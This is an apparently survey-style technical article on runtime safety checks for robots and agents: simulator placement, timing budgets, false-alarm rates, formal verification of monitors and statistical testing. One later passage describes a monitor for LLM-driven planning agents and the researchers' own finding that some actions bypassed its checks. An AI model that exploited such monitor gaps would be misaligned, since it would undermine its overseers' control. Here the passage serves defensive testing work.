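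All of Bolla's tests took place in simulation, where the program could copy the world perfectly and rewind it. Even so, the filter was too slow for the robot, which moved for a quarter of a second between decisions. The check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds if the first movement was safe and 5 to 8 seconds if it was not.

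## What on-board checking costs and where the simulator should run

A simulated check uses computing time and electrical power, and it sometimes rejects safe commands. The computers that would run the check fastest are too large and use too much power for a robot to carry. Designers can run the simulator on the robot, on a nearby server (often called an edge server), or in a cloud data center. Running it farther away makes more computing power available but also makes the robot depend more on a connection that may fail.

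### Three places for the simulator

Zhong and colleagues timed their learned world model on a robot's computer and on a server connected by a local network. For each decision, the model predicted the next 2 seconds for each of 16 candidate movements.

| | On the robot | On a nearby server |
|---|---|---|
| Median decision time | 590 ms | 165 ms |
| Time that 99% of decisions met | 870 ms | 310 ms |
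| Power used on the robot | about 62 W | about 14 W |
| Power used by the server | None | 310 W |

Running the simulator on the server was more than three times as fast as running it on the robot, and it used less of the robot's battery. But 0.4% of the server's answers missed a 300-millisecond deadline, according to the paper. The true share may be higher, because 1% of decisions took 310 milliseconds or more. A late answer does not make the robot less safe, because the fixed check on geometric and mechanical limits always runs on the robot and takes only 14 milliseconds.

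A cloud data center has even more computing power, but messages take longer to get there and back. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) puts the average round trip at about 100 milliseconds, while a robot's fast control loops have only tens of milliseconds per cycle. The delay is acceptable for slower decisions, such as what to do next in a task.

Research on where to run a robot's policy offers related evidence about where to run the simulator. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) finds that running the policy on a server is usually faster than running it on the robot's own computer, except over 4G or slower connections or when the data center is far away. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites research in which running the policy on the robot shortened battery life by up to about 45%. An on-board simulator would also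 draw power from that battery.

A rover on Mars cannot use a server on Earth, but it can carry a second processor. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) describes how engineers reused the processor that Perseverance had carried to communicate with its helicopter. This smartphone chip from the mid-2010s runs more than 100 times faster than the rover's main computers. The rover uses it to work out its location, not to check commands, but a detailed on-board simulator would need similar hardware. The chip is less reliable than the main computers. Engineers had to isolate about 25 damaged bits in its memory, and it now repeats each calculation so that a main computer can check that the results match.

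### A cloud twin for the TurtleBot3

*Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which a digital twin in the cloud must approve each movement command before the robot executes it. The robot is a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small two-wheeled machine with a laser scanner that measures the distance to its surroundings at 360 angles. It sends each command it computes to the twin, along with its sensor readings and speeds. If the twin rejects the command, the robot takes new readings and computes another.

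The researchers moved the check off the robot because its Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, has little processing power to spare for analyzing the scans. They wanted the twin to deal with two sources of uncertainty. Dust or sensor noise can corrupt the scan, and mud, sand or a slippery floor can make the robot move more slowly than its wheels turn. The twin has three rules:

- The robot's braking distance must not exceed the distance to the nearest obstacle within 30 degrees of its heading.
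- The expected speed, at which the wheels turn, must not exceed the robot's actual speed by more than a set tolerance.
- A laser reading must not differ sharply from the readings on both sides of it. If it does, the twin treats it as dust or a fault.

The third rule assumes that a real obstacle always appears in more than one reading. At 3 meters, neighboring laser beams are about 5 centimeters apart, so a thin chair leg might appear in only one reading. The twin can evaluate all three rules from current readings, so this is explicit monitoring, although the design also allows for simulations.

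The experiment tested only the speed rule. The robot drove over a yoga mat with objects underneath, while the twin checked and corrected the robot's speed. If the robot fell too far behind its expected speed, the twin increased the commanded speed by half the difference, up to the robot's maximum. Without the twin, the robot got stuck on a small bump after about 100 seconds, got free much later, and then got stuck again for the rest of the run. With the twin, it got over the same bump and two later obstacles.

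Betzer and colleagues report that the twin reduced the difference between actual and expected speed by up to 41%. That figure is the fall in mean squared error, from 0.0017 to 0.0010, and squaring makes the improvement look larger. Taking square roots gives the typical error, which fell by about 23%, from 0.041 to 0.032 meters per second. The published graphs show only one run with the twin and one without.

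The result shows that a remote monitor can help a robot keep moving on rough ground. It provides little evidence about safety, because the experiment did not test the braking rule. The experiment also did not test the approval loop. In the published code, the twin sends a message only to change the speed, so the robot does not wait for permission. The paper does not report a measured delay.

*A Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Analysis and Mitigation for Autonomous Robots*, by Boudjadar and Frasheri, reports that the digital twin usually responded in 0.143 to 0.2 seconds, just fast enough for a robot that takes new readings every 0.2 seconds. Sometimes it took 0.25 seconds, and some corrections came too late. Most of the delay came from communication, so a faster cloud computer would help little. In 0.25 seconds, a TurtleBot3 at its top speed of 0.22 meters per second travels about 5.5 centimeters,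 while a car at 50 kilometers per hour travels about 3.5 meters.

### When the connection is slow, cut or compromised

If the connection were lost, a robot using the 2024 design would stop, because it needs approval for every command. In the successor design, the twin steps in only when it detects a problem, so the robot would carry on without the check. Stopping is better for a small robot on a laboratory floor, but it would be bad for a drone in flight.

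A slow connection can be harder to notice than a lost one. It also brings back the time-of-check gap, because the twin may approve a command for a position the robot has already left. *Embodied AI in 6G Networks* (2026) proposes that each update from a twin carry a timestamp and an estimate of its uncertainty. Before acting, the robot checks whether the update is recent and certain enough for that action. If it isn't, the robot ignores the update and relies on its own sensors or moves more cautiously.

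An attacker who controls the connection can forge approvals. The sample configuration that Betzer and colleagues published sends the robot's data and the twin's corrections through a public test server. This is convenient for a demonstration, but anyone who knew the channel's name could have sent the robot a speed command. Encryption and authentication would prevent that attack, but not one on the cloud computer itself. The review *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that the robot itself must be able to reject cloud commands that arrive late or break its safety limits.

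### Fitting the check into the control cycle

A robot that checks every command has to finish each check before the next command is due. Suppose it simulates *K* candidate actions for *H* seconds each, using a simulator that runs *S* times faster than real time. If the control cycle lasts *T* seconds, the check fits only if

*K* × *H* ÷ *S* ≤ *T*.

For example, a hypothetical warehouse robot chooses a new movement every 200 milliseconds. Before each choice, it simulates 4 seconds of each of 12 possible movements, a total of 48 simulated seconds. If its simulator runs 300 times faster than real time, this takes 160 milliseconds and leaves 40 milliseconds for reading the sensors and checking the rules.

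If the designer doubles the horizon to 8 seconds, the simulation takes 320 milliseconds and no longer fits in the time available. A server ten times as fast would take 32 milliseconds. The result would arrive in 42 milliseconds over a local network with a 10-millisecond round trip, or in 132 milliseconds from a cloud data center with a 100-millisecond round trip. The cloud option fits on average but leaves little time for extra network delay.

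The formula also leaves out fixed processing time, which can be long. In the measurements by Zhong and colleagues, the 16 predictions took 31 milliseconds each on the robot, or 496 in total. Processing the camera images took another 78. Together these account for 574 of the 590 milliseconds.

For a stored command sequence, the checker has only one path to simulate, but that path may be a day long. At 600 times real time, simulating 24 hours takes 144 seconds. That is far longer than any control cycle, but it doesn't matter if the robot can wait a few minutes before it starts.

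Checks that only evaluate rules take little time. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) measured less than 0.72 microseconds for its checks before execution, although sending a message between programs on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. In *GARV* (2026), the rule checker RoboGuard took less than a millisecond per plan, not counting the time language models needed to produce the plan. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) runs a slower monitor while the robot carries out its current action, so the robot hardly waits for it.

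| Check | Time taken | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* | Under 0.001 ms | 1–100 ms (typical control cycles) |
| One step of RAVEN II's arm model | 0.011 ms | 1 ms |
| RoboGuard's rules in *GARV* | 0.5–0.7 ms | Not stated |
| Monitor in *VLA-Corrector* | 27 ms | 100 ms |
| Consequence engine, 30 actions for 10 seconds each | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| World model of Zhong and colleagues, on the robot | 590 ms | No fixed limit, since the robot does not wait |
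| RABIT with its simulator | About 2,000 ms | No fixed limit |

A slow computation can make a robot fail even if the answer is right. *EmbodiedIntentBench* (2026) tested this with simulated missions in which robots kept moving while they analyzed camera images. When the experimenters doubled the computing delay, successful missions fell from 218 to 186 because the robots had time to process fewer images. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor takes to diagnose a problem may cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent.

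### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is bad, and a checker detects 99% of the bad commands and wrongly refuses 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 commands, 100 are bad, and the checker refuses 99 of them. It also refuses 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so only 99 of its 1,098 refusals, or about 9%, are correct.

Better detection would hardly change this. A checker that caught all 100 bad commands would still raise about ten false alarms for every real one. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, since about half the alarms would then be real.

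Benchmarks can hide the problem because they usually contain many bad commands. If half the commands in a test are bad, 99% of the same checker's alarms are real. Developers can measure the detection and false alarm rates in such a test, but to predict how many alarms will be real, they also need to know how often bad commands occur in normal use.

A longer command sequence is more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a checker wrongly refuses 1% of good commands, and its errors are independent, it will refuse at least one command in about 40% of good 50-command sequences. An operator who keeps getting such refusals may start to override them without looking.

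A second checker can filter the alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, about 98 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 91% are real. Together, the two checkers miss one more violation in 100,000 commands than the first does alone.

### What a refusal costs

With about ten false alarms for every real one, refusing every flagged command is worthwhile only if an average accident is worse than about ten unnecessary refusals. Whether it is depends on the robot and what it does after refusing.

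An emergency stop during surgery could leave the surgeon unable to move an instrument while the patient is bleeding. Holding the arm in its last safe position for a millisecond would do almost no harm. A surgical robot can therefore tolerate many more false alarms if it first skips the flagged command and stops completely only when the problem continues.

On Mars, an unnecessary stop usually just causes a delay. Perseverance's estimate of its position can be off by up to 35 meters after a long drive, so the rover may miscalculate that it is too close to dangerous ground and stop early. NASA JPL says that getting its location and new instructions from Earth can then take a day or more. Even a ten-day delay is much better than losing the rover, so a cautious checker makes sense there.

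In a laboratory, the harm done by stopping the robot depends on the experiment. Some chemicals can wait for a researcher to return, but living cells may not survive until morning. Automata (2026), a company that sells laboratory automation, says that errors in an overnight cell culture run could ruin the experiment and set a laboratory back by months. A false alarm that halts the run could do the same damage. Even so, it may be worth risking the run to refuse a command that would drive the arm into an expensive machine.

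Stopping can also endanger or obstruct other people. On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks.

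A checker that refers commands to a person could create the same problem, although Waymo's cars were asking for confirmation rather than running the simulated check described here. The problem grows with the fleet, since hundreds of waiting cars can block a city's streets. A single emergency can also increase the number of requests and cut the connection needed to answer them. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and later decided to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

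An aircraft cannot stop, which is partly why the designers of Auto GCAS put avoiding nuisance activations ahead of preventing collisions. Even robots that can stop may finish fewer tasks if they stop too often. When Zhong and colleagues added their fixed check to a simulated robot arm, collisions fell from 18% of attempts to 4%, but attempts in which the arm got stuck rose from 12% to 17%. Task success hardly changed, going from 54% to 55%. Adding the world model reduced stuck attempts to 9%.

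### Errors that the planner and checker share

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the planner. Suppose a planner produces a dangerous plan 1 time in 100, and a checker misses 1 dangerous plan in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous plan passes the check 1 time in 10,000.

Now suppose a tenth of the dangerous plans result from an error in a map that the planner and the checker both use. The checker will miss all of those, so dangerous plans will get through about 11 times in 10,000, even though the checker works as well as before on the rest.

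This can happen without any language model. The TurtleBot3 researchers first considered estimating the robot's actual speed with mapping software that relied partly on its wheel sensors. When the wheels spun in place, this software reported that the robot was moving. The twin would have compared the wheel speed with another estimate based on the wheels, so it would have missed that the robot was stuck. The researchers switched to software that used only the laser scanner, which could detect that the walls were not getting closer.

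The repeated calculations on Perseverance's second processor can reveal a random memory fault, but not a mistake in the algorithm, which would appear in every run. Perseverance's ground planning tools share the rover's scheduling algorithms, so they could also repeat an error in those algorithms instead of exposing it.

A separate model gives better protection, especially if it uses different sensors and different people wrote it. But *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that a robot's parts can also fail together because they make incompatible assumptions. For example, if the planner measures distances from the arm's base and the checker from the gripper, the checker may approve a movement that causes a collision or reject a safe one.

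### Detailed and simple simulators

A detailed simulator can allow movements that a simple one has to refuse. Suppose a robot 1 meter wide must pass through a 1.6-meter gap. If the detailed simulator needs a margin of 20 centimeters on each side, the robot needs 1.4 meters and can go through. A simple simulator with larger errors might need 40 centimeters on each side, or 1.8 meters in total, so the robot would have to find another way.

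But a detailed simulator has more code and more physical parameters, any of which may be wrong. Splitting it between several computers makes it even harder to verify, because messages can arrive late or out of order. Huang, Topcu and colleagues call verifying such digital twins a fundamental challenge. Their method translates the uncertain parts of a twin into a finite state machine, a model that moves between a limited number of states, and adds explicit message delays. This verifies only the simplified model, so somebody still has to show that it represents the twin accurately.

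A robot could run the simple simulator first and use the detailed one to review any commands the simple one refuses. This would reduce false alarms, but if the detailed simulator can overrule a refusal, safety again depends on the detailed simulator. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by making their fixed check's decision final, but then its false alarms cannot be overruled either.

### Proving that a monitor follows its rules

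A monitor can contain programming mistakes. Engineers at NASA write some of their monitors in the language Copilot, which is unrelated to the Perseverance planning tool of the same name. A compiler translates the rules into C, which flight computers can run. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a program that tries to prove that each translation is correct.

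In one example, a thermostat averages the last five temperature readings and turns the heating on if the average is below 18 °C and off if it is above 21 °C. CopilotVerifier first proves that the original rules and the C program start with the same five values. It then proves that if their stored values match before a new reading, they will match afterwards, and that both versions will switch the heating in the same circumstances. By induction, the two versions behave identically for any series of readings. An automatic solver proves the dozens of small statements that this requires.

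CopilotVerifier also checks that the C program cannot crash through errors such as reading outside its memory. In another mode, it proves that the program can crash only where the original rules would also fail. While testing it, the developers found several bugs in the Copilot compiler. For example, the C code for the sign function returned 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor that used this function could have raised a false alarm or missed a violation even though its rules were correct.

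One of the case studies includes a simple prediction. It warns a drone when another aircraft is getting too close, partly by calculating when the two will be nearest to each other. If *s* is their relative horizontal position and *v* their relative velocity, the time until then is

*t* = −(*s* · *v*) ÷ (*v* · *v*).

If the other aircraft is 2,000 meters away and approaching directly at 100 meters per second, *t* is 20 seconds. The formula assumes that both aircraft keep flying straight at constant speeds. This prediction is much coarser than a full simulation, but the formula is short enough for CopilotVerifier to prove that the whole monitor was translated correctly. The main proof took less than a second. It shows that the C program performs the same calculations in the same order as the original monitor, but it does not show that both aircraft will fly straight.

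NASA's Langley Research Center also flew Copilot monitors on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. To support the case that the monitors were safe to fly, the team used CopilotVerifier to prove that the C code matched the rules. The proof did not show that the monitors would run in time. For the limits on time and memory, the team relied on randomized tests and measurements of memory use. It also used randomized tests to show that the monitors would not crash.

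The proof also depends on other software. CopilotVerifier analyzes the program after a standard C compiler has processed it with little or no optimization. If engineers use stronger optimization for the flight version, they have to trust that the compiler doesn't change the program's behavior. They also have to trust the code that responds to an alarm. The proof cannot rule out a mistake in a rule itself, such as 81 °C instead of 18 °C.

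*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) avoids the translation from rules to C by writing the monitor in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The monitor, designed for robots that work beside people, uses the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal to choose one of four risk levels. A safe situation lets the robot continue, a warning slows it down, danger triggers a protective stop, and an emergency triggers an emergency stop.

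The main theorems cover all possible inputs. The monitor never chooses an action that its policy forbids at the current risk level, and it lets the robot continue at normal speed only if it has classified the situation as safe. It also chooses the least restrictive action that the policy allows, which rules out one kind of unnecessary intervention, such as an emergency stop when the policy requires only a lower speed.

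These theorems hold for every choice of thresholds, even a stopping distance of zero, so they do not show that the risk level is right. They also hold if a sensor reports that a person is 3 meters away when that person is within reach of the arm. Rashid ran the monitor on seven written scenarios, without a physical robot or live sensors. The monitor does not predict what will happen next, and Rashid notes that adding prediction would require new proofs.

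## How checking at run time compares with testing before deployment

A runtime check uses the robot's actual state and can stop a command, but it checks only one case at a time. Testing before deployment covers many situations that might occur, and it can expose a fault while engineers still have time to change the design. For example, if a test shows that a rover's heater draws too much power, engineers can redesign the heater, whereas a runtime check can only block the command to turn it on.

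Caldas and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their study of both methods for robots built on the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework. Runtime verification gives precise information about a system's behavior, but only for the runs that actually happen.

### What clean test runs prove

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

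(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same bound for medical treatments that doctors have tried on only a few patients. The bound is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
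| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

If each run took five minutes, 300,000 runs would take one robot almost three years, working day and night. One failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 runs. If engineers then fixed the fault, they would strictly have to start counting again, because the design would be new.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion test runs without a failure. Simulation makes that many runs more practical, and mathematical proof can reduce the number needed. If a proof covers 99.9% of the possible inputs, testers only have to sample the rest, and three million runs would be enough.

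The bound applies only to the mix of situations that the testers sampled. Suppose a robot always fails in dust storms, which occur on 1 day in 1,000. It has a 74% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen test days. If it does, the testers would correctly conclude that it fails on less than 1% of days, but it would still fail in every dust storm. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which covers object detection by laser scanner, therefore applies the calculation to each condition separately. A robot that had to meet the 1-in-100,000 target in each of ten kinds of weather would need three million runs without a failure.

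The runs also have to be independent, so a thousand video frames from one drive do not count as a thousand trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a long period of continuous operation.

Testing can show the conditions under which failures begin, as well as how many occur. *ROBOGATE* (2026) used 20,000 trials of a simulated robot arm to estimate the thresholds at which its success rate crossed 50%. The friction threshold was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.55. The threshold for an object's mass was 0.42 kilograms, but the interval ran from 0.10 to 0.75 because the effect of mass depended heavily on other properties. Engineers could turn the friction threshold into an operating rule if the robot could estimate friction before lifting an object. A runtime check on a single object could not have found that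 threshold.

### A neural network that points a satellite

The Aerospace Corporation's small satellite, which had to keep its sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun, is a rare case with published results from before and during flight. Hobbs and colleagues used trial and error in simulation to train a neural network to choose where the satellite should point, keeping it within 30 degrees of a target direction without breaking the Sun rule. The tests became more realistic in stages.

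| Stage | Real equipment | Tests before flight |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook simulation | None | Thousands |
| More detailed simulation | None | Not stated |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The spacecraft's processor | 10 |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The processor, a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, and reaction wheels | 8 |

At every stage, the network's commands changed the state of a simulated satellite, and the network based its next command on the new state. Spacecraft engineers often replay recorded data instead, which can show that software runs correctly but not how one decision affects the next.

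Ten processor-in-the-loop tests, which used the real processor, revealed both of the faults that Hobbs and colleagues describe, after thousands of simpler tests had missed them. The network was sending commands too often, so the satellite did not have enough time to settle between turns. The waypoints, the directions in which the network commanded the satellite to point, were also calculated incorrectly. Thousands more textbook simulations would have lowered the statistical bound without necessarily revealing either fault.

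Eight realistic, hardware-in-the-loop tests were too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if all eight had gone perfectly and had been a fair sample of flight conditions, a failure rate of 31% would still have been plausible. The case for flying depended more on how consistently the network behaved from one stage to the next.

In orbit, the satellite turned away from its target as the Sun approached and kept to the 45-degree rule. The simulated and actual orientations usually differed by less than 5 degrees, and they differed most while the satellite was settling after big turns. But the team ran these simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state. Hobbs and colleagues say nobody could know this state precisely enough days or weeks ahead, so tests before flight can show trends and likely limits but not the exact path.

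The comparison is better evidence for a runtime check than for predictions made in advance, because an on-board simulator would have the measured starting state. It also suggests that a check with these models would need to keep the predicted path at least 5 degrees from the limit, and farther after a big turn.

The team also tested a watchdog, a program that predicts whether the network is about to perform badly. They fitted a statistical model to simulation data, relating activity inside the network to its chance of meeting both the pointing and Sun requirements. On data from the flight, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

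The satellite had to turn away from the target to protect its sensor, so the pointing failure was not a malfunction. Calculating the Sun's path might have given the same warning, but the paper does not compare this with the watchdog. It also describes only one such event, which is not enough to estimate how often the watchdog would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

In the satellite study, Hobbs and colleagues describe guardrails that can change or replace unsafe commands, but they leave the result that matters most for runtime checking, how well the guardrails performed, to a future paper. Readers cannot tell whether a guardrail ever changed or replaced a command, or whether it would have worked if the network had issued a dangerous one. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a review, argues that reports of such flights should state what safety supervision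 was in place, when operators intervened and how much authority the learned controller had. On the European satellite OPS-SAT, for example, a team tested software, timing and wheel-speed commands in orbit, but a learned controller never steered the satellite using feedback.

In *LeLaR*, Djebko (2025) compared an earlier neural controller with the satellite's default controller in orbit under identical mission conditions. A similar comparison with a guardrail on and off would show what it contributes, but operators would be reluctant to switch it off near a dangerous limit.

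### Which faults each method finds

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on testing robots. The table combines its account of testing with Caldas and colleagues' account of runtime monitoring.

| Method | What it is good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of single functions | Coding mistakes, early and cheaply | Misses faults between components |
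| Tests of connected components | Mismatched messages, timing conflicts | Leaves out much of the robot and its surroundings |
| Simulation of the robot | Failures in dangerous or varied scenarios | Models friction, wear and sensor noise imperfectly |
| Tests on real hardware | Wrong assumptions in the simulation | Slow, costly and hard to repeat |
| Field tests | Unexpected behavior in the working environment | Hard to automate |
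| Runtime monitoring | Violations in actual operation | Covers only what happens, and adds computing load |

Most published research concerns tests of the whole robot. Chur and colleagues counted 43 papers on simulation and 41 on field-based testing, but only 7 on connected components and 3 on single functions. Companies may do many routine tests without publishing them. Still, a team that first discovers a fault in the complete robot may struggle to work out which part caused it.

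The review found no robotics papers on boundary value analysis (testing just inside and just outside a limit), although it is an obvious way to test a checker. For the rover's 20% battery rule, engineers could submit one sequence that should end at 20.1% and another at 19.9%, and see whether the checker accepts only the first.

Testers also need a way to decide whether the robot acted correctly, which Chur and colleagues call the oracle problem. A robot may have several good ways to cross a room, so comparing its path with a single correct answer would not work. Operating rules help because a tester only has to check whether the robot broke one. In one of the reviewed studies, a program generated random virtual crop fields and checked a farm robot against fixed rules, which exposed navigation failures. A team could use the same rules in its tests and its runtime monitor, but then a mistake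 in a rule would affect both.

Caldas and colleagues drew up 20 guidelines for runtime verification and field-based testing, and received 55 responses to questionnaires about them. Most respondents agreed with the guidelines, but some doubted that the benefits would justify the work. One warned that after all the effort of building artificial faults, "you're still going to miss so many real faults". Another, who was developing a system to find cracks in tunnels, said a detailed simulation would run at less than 0.3 times real time even on a very good computer. Predicting 10 seconds ahead would then take over 33 seconds, so the simulation would be too slow to check a moving robot's next action.

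### Trying out a monitor in simulation

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested a monitor in simulation before anyone used it in the field. The monitor supervises software agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys, so the experiments involved no physical robots, but the method is close to the check described here. The monitor applies each proposed action to a copy of its world model, checks the result against rules about place, timing and message content, then allows or discards the action.

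Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks for each of the two military settings. With all its rules active and its strictest policy, the monitor stopped every one. They acknowledge that the miss rate could still be as high as 29.9% after no misses in nine attempts. (The formula above gives 28%, but they use a slightly different one.) They then generated 400 random scenarios for each setting, some with attacks and some without. The monitor again made no mistakes, which lowered the bound on the miss rate to 1.8%. But all these scenarios were variations on seven basic types, so the bound does not cover kinds of attack that the team had not thought of.

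The random tests, while still in development, exposed a fault in the monitor that the written tests had missed. The monitor looked up permission to open a data channel under one name and permission to release a record under another. In the written attack nobody had permission, so the monitor refused correctly despite the fault. In the random scenarios some users had permission, and the monitor refused 33 out of 33 legitimate requests. In service, the fault would have caused a false alarm for every legitimate request.

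The team also compared the monitor's results on timing and order with those of an independent program. Both flagged the same 6 of 32 moments in the evacuation scenarios.

In a further 400 simulated missions, a simple planner with no access to the rules had to deliver a casualty's record. Without the monitor, it delivered every record but broke a rule in 77% of missions. Adding the monitor prevented all violations but reduced deliveries to 85%. The planner abandoned the other 60 missions, and in each of them no permitted destination was within reach, so none of these deliveries was lost to a false alarm.

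The monitor refused more actions from a small language model, averaging 4.6 per mission over 12 missions without an attack. The model could propose another action after each refusal, but operators would want to know about the interruptions before relying on the system.

Finally, the team tried to get around the monitor and found that some actions could produce a forbidden result without going through the relevant check. They fixed these gaps and repeated all the experiments. The rules had been correct, so testing them alone would not have revealed the problem.

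### Whether a runtime check can replace testing

As in Simplex, a runtime check spares engineers from proving much about the software that writes the commands, and it seems to make the statistics much easier too. Suppose a planner produces a dangerous command in 1 run out of 1,000, and a checker misses 1 dangerous command in 100. The robot then carries out a dangerous command in 1 run out of 100,000. Showing this directly takes 300,000 clean runs. Showing the two rates separately takes 3,000 clean runs of the planner and 300 dangerous commands that the checker catches without a miss. (Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined figure is about 90%.)

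The 300 dangerous commands are hard to find because they have to resemble the ones the planner would really produce. A planner that makes one mistake in 1,000 runs needs about 300,000 runs to make 300. Engineers can invent dangerous commands much more easily, as they did in the tests of the surgical robot and RABIT. But a checker may catch all the invented mistakes and still miss the planner's real ones, especially if the checker and the planner rely on the same faulty map or language model.

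*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) tests a runtime check that predicts where a person near a robot could move, and reuses each real prediction failure many times. A dangerous failure happens when the person moves outside the predicted region and the robot touches them during a movement the check had judged safe. The researchers count how often recorded people leave the predicted region, then replay each of these failures at random positions around the robot and random moments in its task to estimate how often contact would follow. Multiplying the upper bounds on the two rates gives an upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures. This bound is reliable only if the random positions reflect how people and robots will actually work together.

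A runtime check needs testing before deployment. Developers have to measure the simulator's error to set its bound, and compare the rules and the map with the real machine. The fallback needs practice runs, which is why the Auto GCAS flight tests included so many automatic recoveries. RABIT's developers tested it with a simulator and cheap arms before letting it supervise expensive equipment.

Some of this work can take place in simulation. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes a detector that warns when a robot's learned policy is heading for failure. Its developers trained it in simulation but still used runs on a physical robot to set its alarm threshold. It did better than detectors they had trained on the real robot at greater expense.

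A runtime check also leaves the original fault in place. If a planner always leaves out the step of opening a door, the checker will reject its plan every time, and the robot will stay safe but never complete the task. A test before deployment would let a programmer correct the planner once.

### Whether testing can replace a runtime check

For some robots, testing before deployment makes a simulated check unnecessary. A factory arm may repeat one movement thousands of times a day in a closed cell, always from the same position. Engineers can test that movement thoroughly in advance, so simulating it before every repetition would add little except delay and a chance of false alarms. The arm would still need a way to stop if somebody opened the cell.

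The same is true of rules that depend only on the command list. Checking LADEE's limit on commands per second gives the same result on the ground as on the spacecraft. It is better to check before transmission, because the operators can correct the sequence immediately.

Testing before deployment is a weaker substitute for checking at run time when the robot's starting state varies. Suppose a rover has ten instruments that may each be working or broken, and it could start the day at any of five battery levels and on any of four slopes. The ground team would have to simulate each new command sequence from all 20,480 possible starting states, while an on-board simulator would only have to simulate it from the rover's actual state. Perseverance was in one of these varying states when a drilling fault left its arm in the laser's path.

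Test results also go out of date when the software changes. Kekatos and colleagues note that organizations often buy language models from vendors who update them on their own schedule. A thousand runs without a failure on last month's model are weak evidence about this month's model. Hobbs and colleagues expect a similar problem if spacecraft start learning in orbit, because engineers will have fewer chances to test each new version before it takes control. They expect such spacecraft to rely heavily on watchdogs and guardrails, but say that nobody has yet established how to verify them.

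Runtime checks can also make testing more productive. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which operators will not trust a system without more tests but will not allow more tests until they trust it. A guardrail can let a team test closer to a dangerous limit. If a satellite gets too close to the limit, the guardrail changes the command and the test continues. Without the guardrail, the team might have to abort the test and lose scarce flight time.

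Afterwards, the team can study the commands the guardrail changed or refused. Caldas and colleagues recommend recording data during field tests so developers can replay it later. If the recording includes each refused command and the robot's state at that moment, engineers can simulate what would have happened without the refusal. Doing this for every refusal would let them estimate the false alarm rate in normal use, which has been reported for few of the systems described here.
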